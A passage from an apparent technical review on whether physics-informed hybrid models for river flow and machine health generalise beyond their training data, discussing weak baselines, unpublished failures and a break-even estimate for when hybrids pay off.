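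Kratzert and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, every attempt to add physics to a properly trained river LSTM had made it less accurate. Xia's results weaken this as a general argument against physical structure, although CaRT+ is a physical model and not an LSTM with physics added. The argument for training on varied data still holds, so a fair test of a hybrid is whether it beats an LSTM trained on many rivers.

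Varied data can help only if records of a similar event exist. The weather model trained without strong tropical cyclones from any ocean, for example, could not forecast them. There are no records of floods larger than any observed so far, or of rivers in a climate several degrees warmer than today's, and there may be no comparable records for a new type of machine.

Having similar events in the training data may not be enough, since the Swiss LSTM's predictions stayed far below the largest floods it was trained on. The inputs must also show which training examples are relevant. At Castle Creek, the catchment's description did not include the leak, so the models could not match the catchment to others that leak.

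A physical simulator can supply artificial records where real ones are lacking. According to Braun and colleagues, many machine-health studies use simulators this way, and some present the gain as better generalisation. They point out that the simulated cases widen the training range, so the model may still be interpolating. The developer discards the simulator after training, so nothing enforces the physics from then on. The approach therefore helps within the range the developer thought to simulate, but provides no fallback beyond it.

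### What published comparisons leave out

The break-even formula requires values for a, b, p and w, which the machine-health studies that Braun and colleagues reviewed rarely provide. Almost none set out to test a model outside its training range, so b is mostly unknown. No study linked its accuracy gains to better maintenance decisions or lower costs, and evidence of such a link would help determine w.

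Few of the studies report the drawbacks of adding physics, including the extra computation. In one that did, a PINN for batteries took roughly 100 times as long to train as the fastest alternative, although it made predictions at a comparable speed. About half of the studies concern lithium-ion batteries or bearings, so even the well-supported results may not apply to other equipment.

Research on a related problem shows how much weak comparisons can distort a field's results. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 82 studies that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid motion faster than standard numerical methods. Of these, 76 claimed to beat the standard method, but 60 of the 76 had compared against a weak version of it. Some compared a fast, imprecise learned solver with a slow, precise numerical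 one, which would also have been faster at lower precision. Others used an inefficient numerical method.

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger numerical methods, which beat the learned methods in seven cases. They also found signs that researchers often leave negative results unpublished. They excluded PINNs and did not study distribution shift, so their percentages do not apply to hybrids. But researchers who propose a hybrid have a similar incentive to choose a weak baseline.

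In the study by Yang and colleagues, the size of the hybrid's advantage depends heavily on the baseline. They report that the hybrid captured 159% more floods of at least the 50-year level than an operational LSTM, but that LSTM had a median NSE of only 0.457 on the benchmark basins, compared with 0.726 for the better research LSTM. They also report the more informative comparison with the research model.

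Weak baselines and unpublished failures would make a look smaller and b larger than they are. If the published estimates are 0.04 for a and 0.20 for b, but the true values are 0.06 and 0.10, the hybrid breaks even when shift occurs in three of every eight cases, rather than one in six.
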